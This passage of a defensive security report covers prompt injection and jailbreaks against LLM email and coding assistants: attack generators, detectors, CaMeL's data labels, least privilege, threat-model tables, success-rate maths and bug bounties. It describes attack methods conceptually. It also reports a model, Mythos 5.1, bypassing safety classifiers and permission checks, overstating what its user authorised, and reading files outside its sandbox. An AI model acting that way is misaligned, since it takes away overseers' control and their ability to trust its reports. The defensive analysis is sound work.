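The likely reason is that the automated attacks are repetitive. If a company trains its staff with 7,000 fake emails that all pretend to come from the boss, the staff may learn to spot those and still pay a fake invoice from a supplier. An automated tool creates a similar problem because it is rewarded whenever an attack works, so it tends to reuse the first trick that succeeds. Both tools had features meant to encourage variety, but these responded to changes in wording. RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

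To measure variety in technique, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, then condensed the descriptions into a list of techniques. They scored, from 0 to 1, how fully the list explained a set of unseen attacks. RL-Hammer's score against Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early in its run.

The evidence that more attacks make a worse defence is weak, though. If the results for the 40 tasks were independent samples, a gap as large as 19 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten. He and colleagues also ran the comparison in three other settings. The larger collection did worse in two, by one and two tasks, and better in the third, by one. The copy that attackers hijacked more often had also kept more of its usefulness, which may explain part of the gap. The results do show that a developer can't assume a larger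 collection is better.

PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, rewards the attack tool for new techniques. In simplified form, the extra reward is

r = S × (1 − E)

where S is 1 if the attack works and E is how fully known techniques explain it. A working attack with E = 0.9 earns only 0.1, while one with E = 0.2 earns 0.8. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request, and gives it feedback on individual parts of its output instead of one score for the whole task.

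Fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained this way. Attackers that kept revising their text still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 tasks on the three models tested. Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 ordinary tasks, three more than before training, so the training doesn't have to make a model less useful.

### Injection detectors

Developers can add an injection detector without retraining the model, and can update it when new attacks appear.

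Published results usually combine detectors with other safeguards, so it is unclear how much the detectors contribute. In the 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, safeguards cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 29% to 11%, a reduction of about 60%. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, where the attacker had 200 attempts, safeguards cut the success rate by only about 27%. The models and tests differ, but a detector should be less useful against an attacker who can keep rewording a message until it gets through.

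False alarms are the main cost. The web scan cited by Damianakis and Psounis found about one injection per 100,000 addresses. Suppose a detector catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags one harmless page in 1,000. If an agent reads a million pages, the detector catches nine of the ten injections and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are real:

9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

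The harm from a false alarm depends on how the application responds. Zorz gives the example of PromptGuard, a detector that throws out suspicious emails. This stops the injection but can also remove information the user needs. If the application instead asks the user about each alarm, the user will soon learn to approve the requests without reading them.

Anthropic's coding agent inspects the results of tool calls for planted instructions and uses a classifier to block potentially dangerous actions. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both checks independently. Checking actions is useful because an attacker can disguise a malicious email more easily than a file upload. But the two checks may share weaknesses, as the company's earlier pair of jailbreak classifiers did.

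Adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences, including ones that stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests.

### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the email

CaMeL, a defence proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), limits the damage that planted text can do if a model follows it. It splits the assistant's work between two models and uses ordinary code to control the tools. A planning model receives the user's request but no emails or web pages, and writes a short program. A reading model extracts information from untrusted text but can't call any tools. The code runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before each action.

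Suppose the user asks the assistant to find the latest travel itinerary in the mailbox and send the flight number to a partner. The planning model writes these steps:

1. Search the mailbox for the latest itinerary, and call the result e.
2. Have the reading model find the flight number in e, and call it f.
3. Look up the partner's address in the address book, and call it p.
4. Send f to p.

Now suppose a stranger sends a fake itinerary containing an instruction for the assistant to forward the user's password-reset emails. The planning model never receives this instruction. The reading model does, and it may try to follow it, but anything it writes can only become f. No step in the plan searches for password-reset emails, and nothing in e can add a step.

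Fixing the steps isn't enough if an attacker can change the data in them. Suppose the user wants the flight number sent to the travel agent whose address is in the itinerary. The plan looks perfectly reasonable, but the stranger has chosen the address. CaMeL therefore attaches labels to every value, recording its sources S and the people allowed to read it, R. If the program computes a value v from a and b, then

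S(v) = S(a) ∪ S(b)

R(v) = R(a) ∩ R(b)

A value computed from a and b keeps the sources of both, and only people who could read both may read it. A document that combines a stranger's email with a confidential price list therefore counts as both untrusted and confidential.

The policy for sending mail might allow a message if the recipient's address comes only from the user or the address book, or if the recipient is already allowed to read the contents. The partner's address comes from the address book, so the message goes out. The travel agent's address comes from the email, so the code stops and asks the user to approve it, unless the travel agent is already allowed to read the flight number. No language model makes this decision, so it doesn't depend on how persuasive the email is.

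On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended system completed 84%.

The loss would be much greater than one task in twelve for users whose assistants mostly handle colleagues' requests, because an assistant can't plan those tasks until it has read the messages. If a user says "do what Ana asks in her last message", the plan depends on whether Ana wants a file, a meeting or a payment, which the planning model can't determine without the message. The user could read the message and repeat the request, but then the assistant would save little work.

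Policies are also difficult to write for some tools. A rule about who may receive a file is easy to state when the agent calls a function that names the file and the recipient. But a browser agent may act only through clicks and key presses, so the developer would first have to work out which clicks amount to sending a file. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns that security rules written in terms of clicks and key presses are difficult to enforce and break easily.

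The planning model also has to read descriptions of the tools it can use. If one is malicious, like those Invariant Labs demonstrated, the attacker's text enters the part of the system that CaMeL treats as trusted. The developer therefore has to choose the tools carefully and check any changes to their descriptions.

### Limiting what the assistant can reach

Developers can apply least privilege, a simpler principle that doesn't require redesigning the whole assistant. It means giving a program only the access it needs for its job. Cline's bot sorted problem reports, so it needed to read them and perhaps attach labels. It didn't need to run commands on a computer that shared files with the program that built releases.

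For coding agents, Willison reproduces advice to run them in a container or virtual machine, restrict their network connections, and keep login keys and personal files out of their reach. An injected instruction to upload a key then fails because the agent has no key. But somebody has to decide what access each task requires, and an agent with too little access will keep interrupting its user.

These limits have to withstand the model as well as the attacker. Anthropic's monitoring found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1, while trying to finish the user's task, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. An outside tester also saw it use a flaw in its isolated test environment to read files outside that environment. Running the model under an account that can't open a folder is therefore a stronger defence than telling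 it in the prompt not to open the folder.

A developer who can't predict every attack can still avoid dangerous combinations of capabilities. Willison's lethal trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, and removing any one of them prevents theft through the model. An email assistant could lose its way to send data out by only drafting messages for the user to send and showing no links or outside images. It could avoid most untrusted content by reading only mail from inside the company, though an attacker might still take over a colleague's account. Or it could work only on a public enquiries inbox, with no access to anything confidential.

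The outward channel is often the easiest to remove, but developers can easily overlook one, as Microsoft did when EchoLeak sent data out through an image. A developer could also restrict the channel partway through a task, for example by letting an assistant send messages freely until it reads a stranger's email and requiring the user's approval after that.

The rule mainly concerns theft. An assistant that can't communicate with the outside could still follow a stranger's instructions to delete a calendar event or open a window. Meta's Agents Rule of Two also covers such actions.

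Damianakis and Psounis describe the rule as a working assumption among practitioners, who think nothing the model does can make an agent with all three properties safe. Developers may want to relax the rule after seeing Opus 5's results, and for a low-value task that might be reasonable. But a company with valuable data that relaxed it would be relying on the next attacker doing no better than the testers did.

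### What these limits leave open

Neither CaMeL nor a permission system can determine whether a document is true. If the stranger's fake itinerary contains the wrong flight number, CaMeL will find the number and send it to the partner, as the user asked. The label shows that the number came from a stranger, so the application could warn the user, but it can't supply the correct number. Similarly, an email can cause the reading model to omit an important warning from a summary without changing any tool call or failing any policy check. Damianakis and Psounis note that even the strongest guarantees of this kind cover only an agent's actions and data handling, and don't stop the model from confusing instructions with data.

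The attacker can also be the user. When the departing employee asks for the customer list, the request and the address both come from the user, so CaMeL's labels don't flag the request. If a user asks for a napalm recipe in the chat window, the policy has no action to check, and only the safety filter examines the text itself.

The safety filter and limits in code are therefore poor substitutes for each other, as the table shows. "Limits in code" includes permissions, policies such as CaMeL's, and fixes to ordinary software.

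| Attack | Safety filter | Source-ranking training | Injection detector | Limits in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks the model to get harmful text | Main defence | Helps if the prompt imitates a trusted source | May recognise familiar wording | Little effect |
| A stranger plants an ordinary request | Little effect | Makes success less likely | Makes success less likely | Main defence: can block the action |
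| A stranger plants a harmful request | Adds a second barrier | Makes success less likely | Makes success less likely | Can block actions, but not harmful text in an answer |
| A user splits a harmful task into harmless parts | Little effect on each part; account monitoring helps more | No effect | No effect | Can restrict the user's tools and data |
| A stranger supplies false information | No effect | No effect | Little effect if the text contains no instructions | Can restrict which sources the assistant uses |
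| The application runs unsafe output | Little effect | Can prevent some attempts | Can prevent some attempts | Main defence: safe queries and restricted accounts |
| A model invents a package name | No effect | No effect | No effect | Can allow only approved packages |
| An outsider exploits a bug in a gateway | No effect | No effect | No effect | Main defence: install the repaired version |
| An eavesdropper studies encrypted traffic | No effect | No effect | No effect | The service can pad or delay its answers |

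## How should a threat model record the difference?

A threat model describes who might attack a system, by what route, against which assets, and what defenses are in place. It should list jailbreaks and injections in separate rows, because they usually harm different people, need different measurements and have different remedies. A company that merges them may give a model access to its email because the model reliably refuses to explain how to make napalm, though this doesn't show that it resists injections. The company may also announce a data breach when a customer has only got the model to give napalm instructions.

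### The email assistant, row by row

The table covers an assistant that can read its user's mail and calendar, look things up on the web and send messages. The user's employer bought it from an application developer, which built it on another company's model.

| Attack | Attacker | Entry point | Barrier to defeat | Asset | Victim | Measure of risk | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
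| Jailbreak for harmful text | User | Chat window | Safety filter | Dangerous knowledge | People outside the session | Cost and breadth of a reusable jailbreak | Model developer |
| Harmful task in harmless parts | User | Chat window, perhaps from several accounts | Account monitoring | Dangerous knowledge | People outside the session | Share of tasks completed before a block | Model developer |
| Ordinary request from a dishonest employee | User | Chat window | Permissions | Customer list | Employer and customers | Records one login can export | Employer |
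| Planted ordinary request | Stranger | Email, invitation, web page | Source ranking, injection detector, permissions | Mailbox and calendar | User and employer | Hijack rate and number of assistants exposed | Application developer, with help from the model developer |
| Planted harmful request | Stranger | Email, invitation, web page | All of those, plus the safety filter | User's name and contacts | User and recipients | Hijack rate after refusals, and number exposed | Application and model developers |
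| False information | Stranger | Email, web page | Checks on sources | Payments and decisions | User and employer | Share of answers that repeat the falsehood | Application developer and employer |
| Unsafe output | User or stranger | Anything that shapes the model's answer | Safe queries, encoding | Other users' data | Other users | What the affected account can reach | Application developer |
| Poisoned training data | Stranger | Text the model learns from | Checks on training data | The model's behaviour | Anyone who uses the model | Documents needed, and access to the data | Model developer |
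| Running up the bill | User or stranger | Long requests or attachments | Spending limits | Budget | Application developer | Highest cost of one request | Application developer |
| Traffic analysis | Network observer | Encrypted connection | Padding | Subject of a conversation | User | Conversations found for each false alarm | Whoever runs the chat service |
| Bug in a gateway | Anyone who can reach it | Network | Software updates | Stored credentials | Application developer and its customers | Time between disclosure and update | Gateway's maintainer, then the application developer |

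The assistant doesn't write software, so it needs no row for invented packages. A coding agent would.

The entry point is the text's original source, which may differ from the input field where it arrived. If a user pastes a stranger's email into the chat window and asks for a reply, the stranger's words bypass any check on incoming mail. According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary of several vendors' documents, such quoted text should have no more authority than a web page. But the vendors disagree on how to rank the model's own earlier messages, so a developer who switches models should check this column again.

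An attack can also need more than one row. A fraudster might send a false notice of a supplier's new bank account and add an instruction telling the model to omit the genuine account from its answer. An injection detector might catch the instruction but leave the false notice in the mailbox.

The last column matters most when a row has several possible owners. For a planted request to send out the price list, the model developer might cut the hijack rate from 5% to 1%, the application developer can require approval for new recipients, and the employer can decide which mailboxes hold price lists. None of them can do the others' part, since the application developer usually can't retrain the model and the model developer doesn't know which recipients the employer trusts. The user can do very little, because the attack may work "without any input directly from the user", as Gavish (2026) writes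 in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*.

Only some rows of the threat model can be closed. The gateway row can be closed once the developer has installed the corrected version, which removes that particular bug. Gavish, who works on the security of Google's own email assistant, writes that indirect injection is not a problem one solves before moving on, so somebody needs to keep testing for it.

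### A jailbreak score in the wrong row

Suppose a company picks a model because jailbreaks succeeded in only 0.1% of tests. If it copies that figure into its threat model's row for planted ordinary requests, it will expect 10 thefts from 10,000 malicious emails. But the tests used requests that the model should refuse, whereas the emails make an ordinary request for a price list. If the assistant obeys 3% of the emails, the company will suffer 300 thefts.

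Google's engineers had to deal with this difference when they built automated tests for Gemini. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes their use of Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a published jailbreak method that searches for prompts that make a model break safety policies, for example by writing hate speech. To test for prompt injection, they kept the search technique but made several changes so that it would look for security violations instead.

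The same model can also do well on one score and badly on the other. Anthropic reported Mythos 5's record injection result in June 2026, within days of the export order over a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. A buyer who looked only at the injection result would have had no warning of the dispute. Reading only about the dispute might have led the buyer to conclude wrongly that the model was easy to hijack.

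Even in its own row, a jailbreak score means little without a note of how the testers judged success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight methods on three small open models. One method translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted, but 2.7% when another model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. One of the tested models had merely translated the request back into English in 31 of 50 answers.

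Testers can judge many injections more easily because they can check whether the assistant took a specific action, such as sending the price list. They lose this advantage if the attacker only wants a slanted summary.

### When a jailbreak is also a data breach

Suppose a customer posts a screenshot of a company's assistant explaining how to make napalm. The safety filter has failed, but the screenshot is not evidence that anyone's data has leaked. A company that treats the incident as a breach may spend the day resetting passwords and writing to customers. It would do better to send the prompt to the model's developer and find out whether it works on other subjects.

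A jailbreak exposes customer data if the application relies on the model's refusals to protect it. For example, an assistant might be able to search every customer's records, which stay private only because the model refuses to discuss other customers. A user who gets past those refusals gets the records. Better safety training would be a poor remedy for this breach, because the next jailbreak would expose the same records. The developer should restrict the search to records the user is entitled to see.

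An investigator can therefore begin by checking what data the session could access. If it could access only the user's own mail and public information, the incident belongs in the jailbreak row, even if the text is alarming. If it could access other people's records, the investigator should read the tool calls to see which records the model retrieved, and fix the permissions whether or not anyone used a jailbreak.

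The jailbreak row still needs a serious estimate of harm. Someone who uses the assistant's answer to make a weapon may injure people with no connection to the company, and the company's logs of customer data would not show those injuries.

### What a 1% success rate means

An attack that works once in 100 tries may sound weak. But if each try is independent, a stranger who sends the assistant 100 malicious emails has a good chance of hijacking it at least once:

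1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A stranger who plants one web page faces a different calculation. If 10,000 assistants read the page and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of hijacks is:

10,000 × 0.01 = 100

The row for planted requests needs both a rate and a number of exposures, because a rate of 1% could mean one stolen mailbox in a small firm or thousands across a popular product.

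The expected number of hijacked assistants doesn't depend on whether they respond independently, but the range of likely outcomes does. If the 10,000 assistants respond independently, the page will almost certainly hijack between 70 and 130 of them. If they all run the same model and respond in the same way, there may instead be a 1% chance that it hijacks all 10,000 and a 99% chance that it hijacks none. The average is 100 in both cases, but only in the second could the page compromise every customer in an afternoon. Real assistants probably fall between these cases, because they share a model but have different users, settings and conversations.

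Independence also fails when some requests are much harder than others. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw each harmful request's chance of success from a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1. Its parameter α controls how many requests have a chance close to zero. The next table compares a fixed chance of 1% with chances that vary but average 1% (α = 0.4, β = 39.6).

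| Attempts at each request | Requests broken if every chance is 1% | Requests broken if chances vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 40% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.99% | 73% |

When the chance of success varies between requests, an attacker breaks the easy ones early, and most later attempts go to the hard ones. Putting an average success rate into the simple formula therefore overstates how many requests the attacker will break by repetition alone. Hijacking tests show the same pattern, including the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported.

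Feng and colleagues use their model to predict the results of long attacks from short tests. If A(n) is the share of requests broken within n attempts, the share broken within a larger number N is roughly:

A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α

Starting from the 40% in the table, this predicts 76% after 1,000 attempts, close to the exact 73%. In their experiments, tests of 100 attempts predicted the result of 1,000 with an average error of one to two percentage points. A simpler baseline was off by about 12 percentage points.

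They also found that the attack that works better on the first attempt may not stay ahead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that made small random changes to the text started behind another method but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. A threat model that ranks attacks by a single try could misrank them for an attacker who tries many times.

Attackers who learn from refusals also break the assumption, because their later attempts are better than their first. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found that almost all the jailbreaks it confirmed on frontier models came from an attacking model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal. These jailbreaks usually took one or two rewrites, and further rewriting added little. Fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. An estimate based on the success rate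 of a fixed prompt would therefore miss most of the danger from an attacker who adapts.

Repeating requests can also make a model look less safe than it is. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B, an old model, 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak. It refused convincingly the first time. After 100 tries at each request, the stricter judge had marked at least one answer as harmful for half of them. This is good evidence that one refusal proves little. But a judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 harmless answers. Some of the successes may therefore be the judge's errors, and some of the answers were incoherent.

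One success may be enough with a reusable jailbreak, so the cost of finding it matters more than the success rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that would cost less than about $14,000. An attacker would need less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, and $24 for the subject where Grok's safeguards were weakest.

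Cost is a fair measure only until somebody shares the method. If 1,000 people use a jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find, the cost is $14 per person.

An injection may also need to succeed only once to harm a victim. As Willison points out, a single theft puts private data in the attacker's hands. But the attacker has to get text into each new victim's assistant, so counting exposures still makes sense.

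### How common planted instructions are

Most of the injections researchers have found on the open web are not attempts to steal anything. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports the scan of 1.2 billion addresses mentioned earlier. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After removing tutorials and news articles about injections, they had 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the scan.

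About 81% of these injections came from the sites' own operators. Another 18% were in material that a site had published for someone else, such as job advertisements, and only 2% were in comments and other user posts. Only a minority of cases therefore fit the usual picture of a stranger planting text on an innocent site.

Khodayari and colleagues added results from two search services for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. More than half were meant to spoil an AI system's output, for example by asking for random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text from AI systems, and about 3,100 to expose bots. Only 13 sought data, and nine of those asked for the system prompt. About 43% used language typical of jailbreaks, though a model would write random numbers or a story about a tiger without a jailbreak. Counting jailbreaks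 by their wording would therefore include thousands that had no refusal to overcome.

The researchers tested 100 of the injections on 13 models by asking them to summarize the pages, each presented in four formats. Small open models followed the planted text 4.2% of the time and closed commercial models 0.6% of the time. The 1% in the calculations above is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude for crude injections, although these models had no tools and could do no damage.

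Models followed 3.9% of injections when they received the page as plain text but 1.1% when they received its original HTML, probably because the HTML shows that a passage was hidden from human readers. An application developer can use this difference by giving the model the page's structure. But about 20% of the HTML trials failed, mostly because the page didn't fit in the model's context window. In six trials, a model warned about the injection and then followed it.

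If an assistant read a million random pages from the archive, about eight would contain an injection. At the commercial models' rate, the assistant would have about a 5% chance of obeying any of them, and if it did, it would probably produce nonsense. This suggests that casual browsing is a small part of the risk for now.

These figures understate the email assistant's exposure, because a thief can choose whom to write to. Common Crawl contains no private email and little social media. A search for known phrases would also miss a message like EchoLeak's, which the researchers wrote as if for the employee. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound for reasons like these. Injections can also stay online for a long time. About two-thirds of the affected pages for which they found a copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then.

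Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reported the 32% rise after comparing the November 2025 and February 2026 editions of the same archive. The figure counts only injections that Google classed as malicious, meaning attempts to steal data or destroy files. Google gave no totals, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The attempts at theft were few and crude, and at least one was a website author's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025, but expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

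Sources disagree somewhat about how organised the authors are. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security) quotes researchers at the security company Forcepoint, who think identical wording on several sites points to shared tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found a lot of repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of cases, but no evidence of coordination. People may just be copying a well-known phrase. Criminals' own products could provide stronger evidence. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools to use against AI agents.

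### What companies pay outsiders to find

Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, show how AI companies separate the rows. Google began paying for reports about its generative AI products in October 2023 and excluded jailbreaks. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) give three reasons. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, which might make it impossible to fix them all.

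The last reason applies almost as well to injections, since an attacker can reword an email as easily as a jailbreak. But a report of an injection may reveal something the company can repair. EchoLeak's discoverers showed Microsoft a link format that its filter missed and a service that forwarded requests to other sites. A new story that gets a model to give a napalm recipe may reveal only that the model needs more training.

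Google's AI bug bounty rules of October 2025 base rewards on what an attack does to the victim. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google pays up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in its most important products, and up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. Those products include Gmail and Calendar, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, and bonuses can raise a payment to $30,000.

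Both articles say the programme excludes prompt injections, which is misleading. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists some of Google's examples of qualifying bugs. One is an injection that summarises all of a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker, and another makes Google Home unlock a door. The exclusion seems to cover injections that only change what the model writes for the person typing. Google asks people to report that kind of problem through the product itself.

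Google had already applied the same principle to poisoned training data. Under its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, poisoning counted only if someone used the model's output to change a victim's account or data.

OpenAI (2026) made a similar distinction in March. Its public safety bounty covers third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for particular kinds of harm, such as biological risks.

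The 50% rule makes reports much easier to check. A reviewer who tries an attack that works half the time has about a 97% chance of seeing it work within five tries. For an attack that works 1% of the time, the reviewer would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance. Brown and Jaycox describe this problem at Google, where staff who fail to reproduce a report can't tell whether the report is wrong or the attack works only about once in 100 tries.

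But the rule doesn't measure danger well. The planted page in the earlier calculation would hijack about 100 of 10,000 assistants, or about 1%, which is far below the rule's 50% threshold. A company that used its bounty rules as a threat model would leave that attack out.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these programmes are too narrow and that companies should pay for jailbreaks that yield dangerous information. It also argues that the 50% threshold is far too high, because a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak. However, OpenAI's announcement applies that threshold to hijacked agents. The post conflates the two attacks and so criticises the rule with the wrong example, although the planted page also supports the conclusion that the threshold is too high.

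The objection to excluding jailbreaks is stronger. A test that counts only victims in the session will miss people whom the user harms later. Brown and Jaycox themselves accept that jailbreaks do harm. The Fable 5 dispute involved no victim in the session, yet it led to what CNAS describes as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

A company may exclude jailbreaks from its public bounty and still consider them important. The same post reports that OpenAI has offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets answers to five biological questions, and that Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for new techniques. Both amounts are higher than Google's basic maximum for taking over part of a victim's account. OpenAI's public programme, according to the post, had rewarded only six reports, with a recent average reward of $250.

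Private campaigns suit jailbreaks in some ways, because the company can keep a dangerous method secret and can set fixed questions, which make impact and duplicates easier to judge. But applicants need relevant experience and must sign a confidentiality agreement, and the campaigns cover only a few subjects, so someone who happens to find a reliable jailbreak for fraud may have no buyers except criminals.

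After the June dispute, Anthropic widened access for one subject by inviting security researchers to report possible hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common severity scale for jailbreaks. A shared scale would help with Google's difficulty in assessing impact, because reviewers could score what a jailbreak lets people do without having to find a victim in the session.

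The company that deploys the email assistant can't run such a programme for a model it doesn't own. It can still list people outside the session in the victim column and record whom to contact at the model's developer when a user gets a dangerous answer.
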